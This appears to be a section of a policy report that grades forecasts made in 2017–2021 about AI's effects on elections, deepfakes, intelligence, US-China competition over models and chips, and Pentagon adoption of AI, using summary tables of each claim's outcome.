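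American campaigns used far more AI in their ads in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or improved with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By October the project had found 220, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). These are undercounts, since no federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. The share of these ads carrying a disclaimer fell from 48% in the Wesleyan Media Project's May report, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, to 31% by September.

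James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the main targets of AI-generated political ads. PolitiFact described a lifelike fake in which he appeared to call Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurried three children past him. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that such ads had not changed votes. The results are weak evidence for that, because the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections and nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the ads.

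Experiments give clearer evidence because they compare people who saw a message with similar people who did not. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes were as persuasive as real video, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This is worrying for anyone who has to correct a lie, but it also means that a forged speech has about the same limited power to persuade as a real one.

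Conversations with chatbots seem to persuade voters more than video ads do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional video ads in earlier elections. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, which most voters would not do.

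The NSCAI predicted that propagandists would send "a million individualized messages", each based on detailed knowledge of the target. At a dollar per million words, a language model could now write a million hundred-word messages for $100. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, though the researchers found no sign of a campaign in the United States. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) predicted that data from the 2026 campaign would help aim later ads at very narrow audiences.

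No campaign of the size the commissioners described is publicly known, so the claim is not yet due, though it leans towards "held". Its premise that personalisation would make such messages powerful looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. Including more factual claims increased persuasion much more, but the most persuasive models were also less accurate.

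Voters have also started asking chatbots about elections, which the NSCAI's chapter does not discuss. The chapter covers AI that writes messages, profiles audiences and ranks posts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also reports an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92 to 95% accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. A 5% error rate would be serious if millions of people relied on the answers to find their polling place.

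### Whether people trust evidence less

Allen and Chan predicted that widespread forgery would erode trust by making once-reliable evidence uncertain. Trust can also erode without any forgery. At the start of 2019, President Ali Bongo of Gabon, who had been ill abroad, looked so stiff in a New Year video that some opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later. Forensic tests afterwards found no sign of alteration in the video.

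Specialists call the benefit that dishonest people get from such doubts the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation kept more support if people had only read about the scandal, but not if they had seen video of it. The experiments took place before good video generators were common, so video may offer less protection now.

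General surveys do not show a collapse in trust in news. The Reuters Institute's survey of news audiences in dozens of countries found that 40% trusted most news most of the time in 2025, the same share as in the two years before.

One could answer that the harm is real but hard to measure. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported experts' fear that voters would start doubting real material, and that a synthetic ad can stir emotions even in viewers who know it is synthetic. A question about trust in the news would measure neither effect. Looking back on 2024, an NPR interviewee described a polluted information environment in which "people just started to give up".

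Election effects are also too small for most studies to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size d in a candidate's support, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

In an even race, detecting a shift of half a percentage point in a candidate's share of the vote takes 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005² = 160,000 people in each group. Few experiments are that large, yet half a point decides some elections. AI could therefore have changed the result of a close election even if there is no evidence that it did.

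The claim about trust partly held. People now doubt real recordings because of AI, and some politicians exploit this, but general trust in the news has not fallen measurably. Readers who give more weight to Walker's argument could rate the claim "held". They could also point to a March 2026 poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), in which 85% of Americans expected AI political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. But the poll measures what people expect of others, and people usually think others are easier to fool than they are themselves.

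One Belfer scenario, in which even good news organisations report hoaxes as real and real events as hoaxes, has only partly come true. News organisations have published hoaxes. Ahmed describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. In 2025 *Wired* and *Business Insider* both removed articles by a freelance writer who apparently did not exist. Cases of careful editors rejecting true stories as fakes are much rarer, or at least harder to find, because a story that nobody runs leaves no public record.

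In the other scenario, forged media disrupts markets or governments. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and American share prices fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. Two days before Slovakia's election that September, a fake recording appeared to capture an opposition leader planning to rig the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

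### Satellites, analysts and insurgents

Allen and Chan thought that machines would photograph and analyse the whole of the Earth's surface every day. The daily photography was almost certain when they wrote. Planet Labs, an American company, had launched 88 small satellites in February 2017 and reached nearly daily coverage of all land by the end of that year. At about four metres per pixel, this coverage produces around nine trillion pixels a day, more than any team of analysts could look through.

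Programs now search some of this material. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo and colleagues used neural networks to search five years of images of coastal waters and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, said in 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 users and that the agency had begun to issue some reports without human involvement. The claim held only partly, because daily images leave out most of the ocean, clouds hide much of the land, and nobody is known to analyse all the images every day.

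Sayler wrote in the CRS report that experts expected AI to be "particularly useful in intelligence due to the large data sets", and they were right. Sayler also listed tools that IARPA hoped to have within four to five years of 2017, such as tools for translating speech in noisy places and for working out where a photograph was taken when it has no location data. These were goals rather than predictions, so they are not graded here, but ordinary commercial models can now do both, often well.

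The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* made a bolder claim, that intelligence would benefit from AI "more than any other national security mission". People outside the agencies can't check this because they can't compare the missions. The commission also wanted the agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project after the commission closed, and in April 2024 the project's *Intelligence Innovation* was still calling for "urgent transformation".

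In another Belfer scenario, AI surveillance ends guerrilla war because fighters can no longer hide. Suppose an area has a million adults, including 1,000 fighters, and a program recognises 99% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 990 fighters and 9,990 civilians, so 91% of the people on its list are civilians. The same problem arises wherever fighters are a small minority. An army that acts on such a list will harm many civilians and may drive some to join the other side.

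Insurgencies have continued under heavy surveillance. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 after twenty years of American drone flights. Few armies have watched a territory as closely as Israel watches Gaza, but Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said in January 2025 that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. The PKK, the Kurdish armed group that fought Turkey for four decades, fits Allen and Chan's prediction better. Turkish drones made it very hard for its fighters to move in the mountains, and in May 2025 it announced that it would disband, though its imprisoned leader had also asked it to.

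The last scenario, in which better AI analysis gives one country a decisive strategic advantage, has not happened. The American government's 2026 threat assessment described China as "driving AI adoption at scale", according to Defense One (2026), so any American lead is under pressure. Good information is also not enough if leaders do not believe it. The *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 more than a year in advance, but officers dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities.

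### Why the technical predictions did better

The predictions about forgery tools and satellite images extended trends in cost and quality already visible in 2017. Companies had commercial reasons to continue those trends because film studios, advertisers and farmers all wanted the products.

The social predictions depended on several more conditions. A forged video has to reach many people, they have to believe it and act on it, and nobody can correct it in time. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, a forgery would succeed only about one time in sixteen. People can also interfere at every step, as Zelensky did. Forecasters who reason directly from a tool to its effect easily overlook how people will respond.

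Automation matters most when it supplies something scarce. Skilled hackers were scarce, so automating their work changed a good deal. Deepfakes added less because lies were already plentiful, and a false caption on a genuine photograph often works as well. Surveillance tools had a similar limit, because armies needed reliable judgements about who was a fighter more than they needed extra pictures.

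| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Amateurs will soon make photorealistic video, audio and document forgeries at scale (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Partly held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Forgeries will defeat some forensic tests (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Machines will image and analyse the whole Earth's surface daily (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Partly held |
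| Belfer Center, 2017 | Forgeries will erode trust in evidence (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Effect on society | Partly held |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Good news organisations report hoaxes as real and real news as hoaxes (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Effect on society | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Commanders face constant impersonation (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; partly matches events |
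| Belfer Center, 2017 | Forged media shakes markets or governments (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Effect on society | Not checkable; a few weak cases match |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Surveillance ends guerrilla war (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Effect on society | Not checkable; does not match events so far |
| Belfer Center, 2017 | Better analysis gives one country a decisive advantage (paraphrase) | Scenario writing | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; does not match events so far |
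| CRS, 2020 | Deepfakes "may soon be capable of fooling forensic analysis tools" (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Not checkable; matches events |
| CRS, 2020 | AI "expected to be particularly useful in intelligence" (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Technical capability | Held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Deepfakes "very difficult to distinguish from authentic messages" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Held |
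| NSCAI, 2021 | Campaigns will send "a million individualized messages" | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Not yet due; leans towards held |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Intelligence will benefit from AI "more than any other national security mission" | Expert consensus | Technical capability | Not checkable |

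## Predictions about competition with China and about computer chips

Advanced computer chips have been the scarce resource in the contest between the United States and China over AI, as skilled people were in hacking. The NSCAI wrote about chips at length in its final report of March 2021, which also contains the boldest prediction about China in any of the six sources.

### What the commissioners warned of

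The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change". Its report was milder elsewhere. The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* gave China "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States and said the gap was "closing quickly". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas".

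Taken literally, the main warning could hardly turn out wrong, because China could have the ability to overtake the United States and never do it. The warning should be graded as most readers in 2021 would have understood it, which is that China would probably lead by March 2031 unless the United States changed course. The commissioners also didn't define "leader", which matters because China is ahead on some measures and behind on others.

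### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Analysts measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models in either test scores or time. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the Chinese models 6% behind in performance in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

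The research group Epoch AI measures how many months pass between an American model first reaching a given level across many tests and a Chinese model doing the same. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives Epoch's estimate as about seven months, and adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. In late November, Sayem Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months. He blamed export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation, which means copying a model's abilities from its answers.

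The percentages can shrink while the delay stays the same. Roughly:

months behind ≈ gap in points / points gained per month

The estimates in months are a safer guide than the percentage gap, which can shrink even when Chinese models stay equally far behind in time. If the best American model scores 50 on a test and the leaders gain two points a month, a Chinese model three months behind scores 44, which is 12% lower. If the American model later scores 90 and gains only half a point a month, because few questions are left to solve, a Chinese model three months behind scores 88.5, which is less than 2% lower. Part of the fall from 15% to 3% may have happened this way.

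All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in 2026, so the true gap may be wider than the published one.

The claim that the gap was "closing quickly" was partly right. Chinese companies took about a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the gap probably widened before it narrowed. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, a similar model.

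### Open-weight models

R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and run it on their own machines. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). Investors had noticed DeepSeek's account of V3, the model on which R1 was built. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the price of the chips, so it is a poor guide to the cost of building such a company from nothing.

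Gul counts three leading American developers against dozens of Chinese ones. *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counts more strictly and finds at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. These developers release their models' weights and sell access at prices meant to undercut American companies. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, against just under 16% for American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times while another downloads it once and serves millions of people.

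The United States still has the most capable AI systems, which is what most people in 2021 would have meant by leading in AI. But by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the commission's warning has arguably already come true if the leader is the country whose models other people can build on. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", but they were concerned about what rivals would do with freely available tools, and they didn't predict that Chinese companies would give the best tools away.

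### Who makes the chips

Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. They were referring to the Taiwan Strait and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

At the launch of the final report, Work said that the United States had a two-generation lead over China in hardware but was "110 miles away", roughly the distance from Taiwan to mainland China, from being perhaps two generations behind. A generation is one step in shrinking the parts of a chip, for example from 7 nanometres to 5. CSIS's *Semiconductors and National Defense* put the United States one or two generations behind. Both statements can be true, because Work was counting the chips that American companies could design and buy from Taiwan, while CSIS was counting what factories in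 the United States could make.

Staying two generations ahead of China in chipmaking was one of the commission's goals rather than a prediction, so it is not graded here. The lead is still roughly that size. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, when the best chips from SMIC, China's leading manufacturer, were somewhere between 7 and 5 nanometres.

The commissioners warned that the American supply of advanced chips was "at risk without concerted government action". Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and in July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act with $39 billion for them. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began production in late 2024 with a version of its 5-nanometre process. CSIS had expected the most advanced chips to be 3-nanometre ones from Taiwan by then. This was nearly right, but Samsung also made some in South Korea.

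The warning can't be checked, because the government did much of what the commissioners asked. Someone could still argue that it was right, since the dependence remains despite the funding. HSToday's *Semiconductors* reports that more than ninety percent of advanced chip production is in Taiwan and South Korea. But China has not blockaded or invaded Taiwan, and it is hard to judge a warning about a disaster that has not yet happened.

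### Export controls and how China got round them

The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. In *Technology Protection*, another chapter of the final report, the NSCAI asked the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse China both these machines and the best older ones, which use longer wavelengths. The chapter recommended only narrow controls on AI chips, to keep the chips from being used in human rights abuses.

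On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further. *High Technology Competition*, a chapter of an online textbook, summarises the rules. They banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopped Americans from helping Chinese companies develop advanced chips, and covered foreign products made with American technology. Nvidia could no longer ship its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

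The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore reduced the exchange speed and legally sold the resulting chip, the H800, in China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the government dropped the exchange-speed test, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

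*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes the next round of export controls. Greg Allen also co-wrote the Belfer report. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to its trade blacklist and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and in December agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

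Controls on equipment also allowed large sales to China. A House of Representatives committee found that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of tools from the five largest suppliers, 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of those suppliers' sales, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China accounted for as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025).

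SMIC made a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone in August 2023 by using older machines to expose each layer several times. The method is slow and produces many defective chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

The commission's claim that well-executed controls "can sustain existing U.S. defense advantages over long periods of time" can't be checked, because it describes only what is possible, and anyone could blame a failure on poor execution.

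### Data against computing power

In the 2020 CRS report, Sayler listed lower barriers to collecting data and cheaper labour for labelling it among China's advantages. The report also cited an estimate that China was on track to have 30% of the world's data by 2030. The estimate can't be checked because there is no agreed way to measure a country's share of the world's data. Chinese officials reported that the country produced 8.1 zettabytes in 2022 and 32.85 in 2023, but they put the year's growth at about 22%, so most of the increase came from a change of method.

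CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* gives the opposing argument of Jason Matheny, then a member of the NSCAI, that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Millions of labelled faces improve a face-recognition program but don't help one that translates contracts.

Language models made his argument stronger. They train mostly on public text, which American companies can collect as well as Chinese ones can. A developer also needs enough chips to use the text. The computing needed to train a model is about:

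C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about six operations per adjustable number for each word or piece of a word in the training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. For GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers and about 300 billion pieces of training text, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Doubling the text doubles the computing, so a country with plenty of data and few chips can't train on most of its data.

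CRS gave data too much weight, and so did much of the writing it summarised. Hunter and colleagues at CSIS credited recent progress to both data and computing power, but the "AI ecosystem" they described did not include chips as a separate part. The NSCAI did better. Schmidt and Work wrote that the need for computing power was "soaring", and they worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs. They were partly right. The leading American models come from three companies, but DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, built models nearly as good with much less money.

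Data may matter more in factories than it has for chatbots. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's cheap open models will spread through its factories and logistics networks, producing data that could give it an advantage in robotics that American companies can't easily copy. This forecast is plausible because robot makers are short of training data. ARI's *The Weakest Link* also counts electricity and talent among China's strengths and argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input.

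### Talent, state direction and private money

In *The Talent Competition*, the NSCAI warned that the United States "risks losing the competition for talent". This can't be checked, since a risk can be real even if nothing comes of it, but events partly match the warning. The think tank MacroPolo, whose data the commissioners used, looked at where researchers with the best papers at a leading AI conference worked. The share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that up to half of the researchers at such conferences in 2022 were Chinese. It concludes that distillation doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese companies.

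The commissioners also thought attracting immigrants was an American advantage "harder for other countries to replicate" than money or hardware. The Quincy Institute likewise calls openness a decisive advantage for the American system. The claim partly held. No rival attracts foreign researchers as the United States does, but China gained ground by training and keeping its own researchers, and hardware has proved at least as hard to copy. In September 2025 the American government made this advantage harder to keep by charging employers $100,000 for many new skilled-worker visas.

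CRS reported that most analysts saw China's "whole-of-government effort" as a distinct advantage, though some said China managed the funding inefficiently. *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (Carter and Crumpler, 2019), a separate CSIS study, also stressed the money and attention the Chinese state was giving AI. The state still directs the effort, and *China's AI Policies* describes a five-year plan for 2026–2030 that organises it around domestic infrastructure and wider access to data.

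The claim was partly right. State support has helped most in industries that need factories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) credits state efforts with giving China a clear lead in batteries and electric cars, but finds "mixed success" in AI. DeepSeek, the company that did most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, had no large state programme behind it.

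CRS also reported that few boundaries separated Chinese companies, universities and the army, and that the government had set up a commission in 2017 to speed the transfer of civilian AI to the military. That transfer has happened. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) shows how the Chinese army draws on civilian AI, and in 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. This doesn't mean that China has an advantage, since American companies supply the Pentagon too. CRS was also right that China "may likely" gain access to American commercial AI, given the distillation campaigns that Anthropic and American agencies described in 2026.

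Allen and Chan predicted in the Belfer report that private spending on AI would exceed the government's, and it did by a wide margin. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it for data centres, while federal spending on non-military AI research was a few billion dollars a year. The NSCAI wanted that federal spending to double annually and reach $32 billion by 2026, but this was a goal, so it gets no grade. Companies already spent more than the government in 2017, but few people expected the difference to become so large, so Allen and Chan's prediction deserves moderate credit.

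### Whether the warning about China was right

The United States still has the most capable models, and its government imposed strong controls 19 months after the warning. This makes the warning hard to disprove. The commissioners will have been right if China takes the lead before March 2031 despite the controls, and if it doesn't, they can say the controls prevented it. Only good evidence that the controls made no difference would count against them. The claim is not yet due, and it may well end up as not checkable.

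It is also unclear how much the warning contributed to the controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people and ideas from this circle moved into government, and Matheny went from the commission to a White House post in 2021. But China had been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019, before the commission finished its work, and the ban on AI chips went beyond what the commissioners recommended.

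The argument for the warning is that Chinese companies got within months of the leaders with limited hardware, and might have passed them with as many chips as they wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. China's lead in batteries and electric cars also supports the warning, since nobody cut it off from a vital input in those industries.

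Sceptics can answer that the controls were weak at first. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for about seven months in 2023, when the American lead was at its widest. On this view, the private spending that followed ChatGPT, which the commissioners neither foresaw nor asked for, kept the United States ahead, and China would not have overtaken it even without the controls. The controls may even have helped China in the long run. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that they "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American tools and took revenue from the companies that make them. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China's drive to end its dependence on foreign tools began long before the controls.

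If Chinese companies buy large numbers of H200s and close the gap quickly, that would suggest that chips had been holding them back, though it wouldn't be proof, because their methods are also improving.

Whether the warning was useful is a separate question, and an easier one. Acting on a warning makes sense if:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance of the harm without action, r is the share of that chance that action removes, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of acting. Suppose China had a 30% chance of taking the lead, which is one way to read "a reasonable chance", and controls would remove a third of that chance. The controls would be worth having if they cost less than a tenth of the loss, so a warning can be worth heeding even if the event it describes would probably never have happened.

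By that standard, the commission's warning was useful mainly because it directed attention to chipmaking machines and to the need for Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The machines have been the hardest part of the industry for China to replace. Whether the warning was accurate is still undecided. People who think the controls did more harm than good could accept all this and still call the warning harmful, since c in the formula includes the lost sales and any speeding up of China's own industry.

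| Source | Wording | Reasoning style | Question type | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | China to overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change" (conditional warning) | Trend extrapolation | Behaviour of states | Not yet due; may become not checkable |
| NSCAI, 2021 | The gap with China "is closing quickly" | Trend extrapolation | Technical capability | Partly held |
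| NSCAI, 2021 | Supply of advanced chips "at risk without concerted government action" (conditional warning) | Expert consensus | Cost and spread | Not checkable |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Export controls "can sustain existing U.S. defense advantages" | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Not checkable |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Only a few big companies and powerful states will afford the biggest breakthroughs (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Partly held |
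| NSCAI, 2021 | The United States "risks losing the competition for talent" | Trend extrapolation | Behaviour of states | Not checkable; partly matches events |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Immigration advantage "harder for other countries to replicate" | Expert consensus | Behaviour of states | Partly held |
| CRS, 2020 | China to have 30% of the world's data by 2030 (paraphrase of a borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Cost and spread | Not checkable |
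| CRS, 2020 | China's "whole-of-government effort" a distinct advantage (borrowed forecast) | Summary of existing literature | Behaviour of states | Partly held |
| CRS, 2020 | Civilian AI will pass to the Chinese military (paraphrase) | Summary of existing literature | Behaviour of states | Held |
| CRS, 2020 | China "may likely gain access to U.S. commercial developments in AI" | Trend extrapolation | Behaviour of states | Held |
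| Belfer Center, 2017 | Private spending on AI will outweigh the government's (paraphrase) | Trend extrapolation | Cost and spread | Held |

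## Predictions about how governments and armed forces would respond

The American government imposed export controls in October 2022, 19 months after the commissioners warned about China, which is quick for a government. Most of the six sources expected it to be much slower to adopt AI, and until late 2025 the Pentagon largely was.

### The Pentagon's 2025 goal

NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* listed three things the Defense Department needed by 2025 to use AI widely: a shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands digital tools, and business practices that use AI. *AI and Warfare*, another chapter of NSCAI's final report, added that troops should have the software to use AI in training, exercises and operations. The goal is not graded here, but the department's progress towards it is useful evidence on the predictions about slow adoption.

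The department made the most progress on infrastructure. In December 2022 it signed cloud-computing contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In December 2025, three weeks before the deadline, it opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial language models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Within about two months, more than 1.1 million of the roughly three million people with access had used it.

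The Department of Defense had more difficulty with its workforce. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department had not defined its AI workforce and so could not identify who belonged to it. Business practices also lagged. The department failed its financial audit every year from 2018 to 2025, partly because it lacked reliable records of what it owned. Software that predicts when an engine will need parts is of limited use without reliable records of where those parts are.

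The commissioners had also asked for a design, by the end of 2021, for one network linking all the services. In April 2025 the GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding its investments in such a network or measuring progress. So by the end of 2025, the Pentagon had most of one foundation and parts of the other two.

The commissioners estimated that the Pentagon spent about $1.5 billion a year on core AI research and development, and they wanted at least $8 billion. Their projection to 2030 showed a large increase as "required to drive the rate of AI adoption higher", though they warned that the budget data behind it were poor. The Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, yet large numbers of its office staff began using AI a few months later, because companies had already paid to develop the models.

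In January 2019, Sayler had reported the opposing view of some experts, who thought it wasteful for the military to duplicate commercial research when companies took products 90% of the way to military use. They were right about office software, but weapons still need military research, so "partly held" seems the best rating for the commissioners' claim.

The commissioners also repeated two forecasts by military leaders. In one, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that "within five years we will lose our ability to project power". American forces were still operating around the world in 2022, and in June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to strike nuclear sites in Iran. On a plain reading the forecast was wrong, though Dunford may have had a war with China in mind, where that ability has not been tested.

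The other forecast, that defence budgets would be "flat or declining", partly held. The department's budget rose from about $705 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $850 billion in fiscal 2025. Prices rose by nearly as much, so the budget was almost flat in real terms until Congress added about $150 billion in July 2025.

### RAND's timetable

Tarraf and colleagues based their timetable for the Pentagon on four questions about each use of AI: how much control the user has over the surroundings, how much data and computing power is available, how fast the system has to answer, and how bad a mistake would be. For example, finding missile launchers in satellite images during a battle resembles finding cats in pictures from the web, but it is far harder because the enemy hides the launchers, communications may fail, there is little time, and an error can kill people.

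Office systems such as hospital records do well on all four questions, so RAND expected them to reach large-scale use first, by the end of 2024. It defined large scale as deployment "to its full potential across DoD", which excluded pilots and isolated uses. The forecast failed because the Pentagon had not reached that level by then. NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force opened to staff in June 2024, was officially an experiment, and the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil only a year after the deadline. One could object that RAND assumed steady investment in data and computing, which the Pentagon did not fully provide.

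Mission-support tools arrived earlier than RAND's order suggests. Maven, which RAND gave as an example of this category, had passed 20,000 users by 2025, before most office staff had an approved chatbot. Commanders had urgent uses for it, including support for Ukraine. This falls within RAND's window of five to ten years, which favours rating the forecast as "held". However, those users are less than 1% of the department, and RAND's forecast was about most such tools, not one successful project.

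The forecast that most AI in weapons would take more than ten years also probably counts as "held". RAND's example was Skyborg, an Air Force project for a software pilot that could fly drones alongside crewed fighters. The aircraft that grew out of this work first flew in 2025. Under a programme called Replicator, the Pentagon promised in August 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it delivered hundreds.

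### Which obstacles remained in 2026

RAND and CSIS both saw testing, data and talent as obstacles to adopting AI, and all three were still obstacles in 2026. Tarraf and colleagues at RAND were also worried about organisation, writing that the Department of Defense had given its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) too little authority, money and information about other projects, "making it exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed".

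That claim proved correct. In March 2021 the NSCAI recommended making the centre the department's hub for AI, but nine months later the Pentagon announced it would merge the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, which gave it some of the authority RAND had thought necessary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office down a level, under the official in charge of research.

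In 2026, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the retired centre director who had commissioned RAND's study, and Philip Reiner wrote the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. They wrote that the government still lacked a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI. This was their opinion, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. But the Pentagon also cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half in May 2025, which suggests that testing was not a priority.

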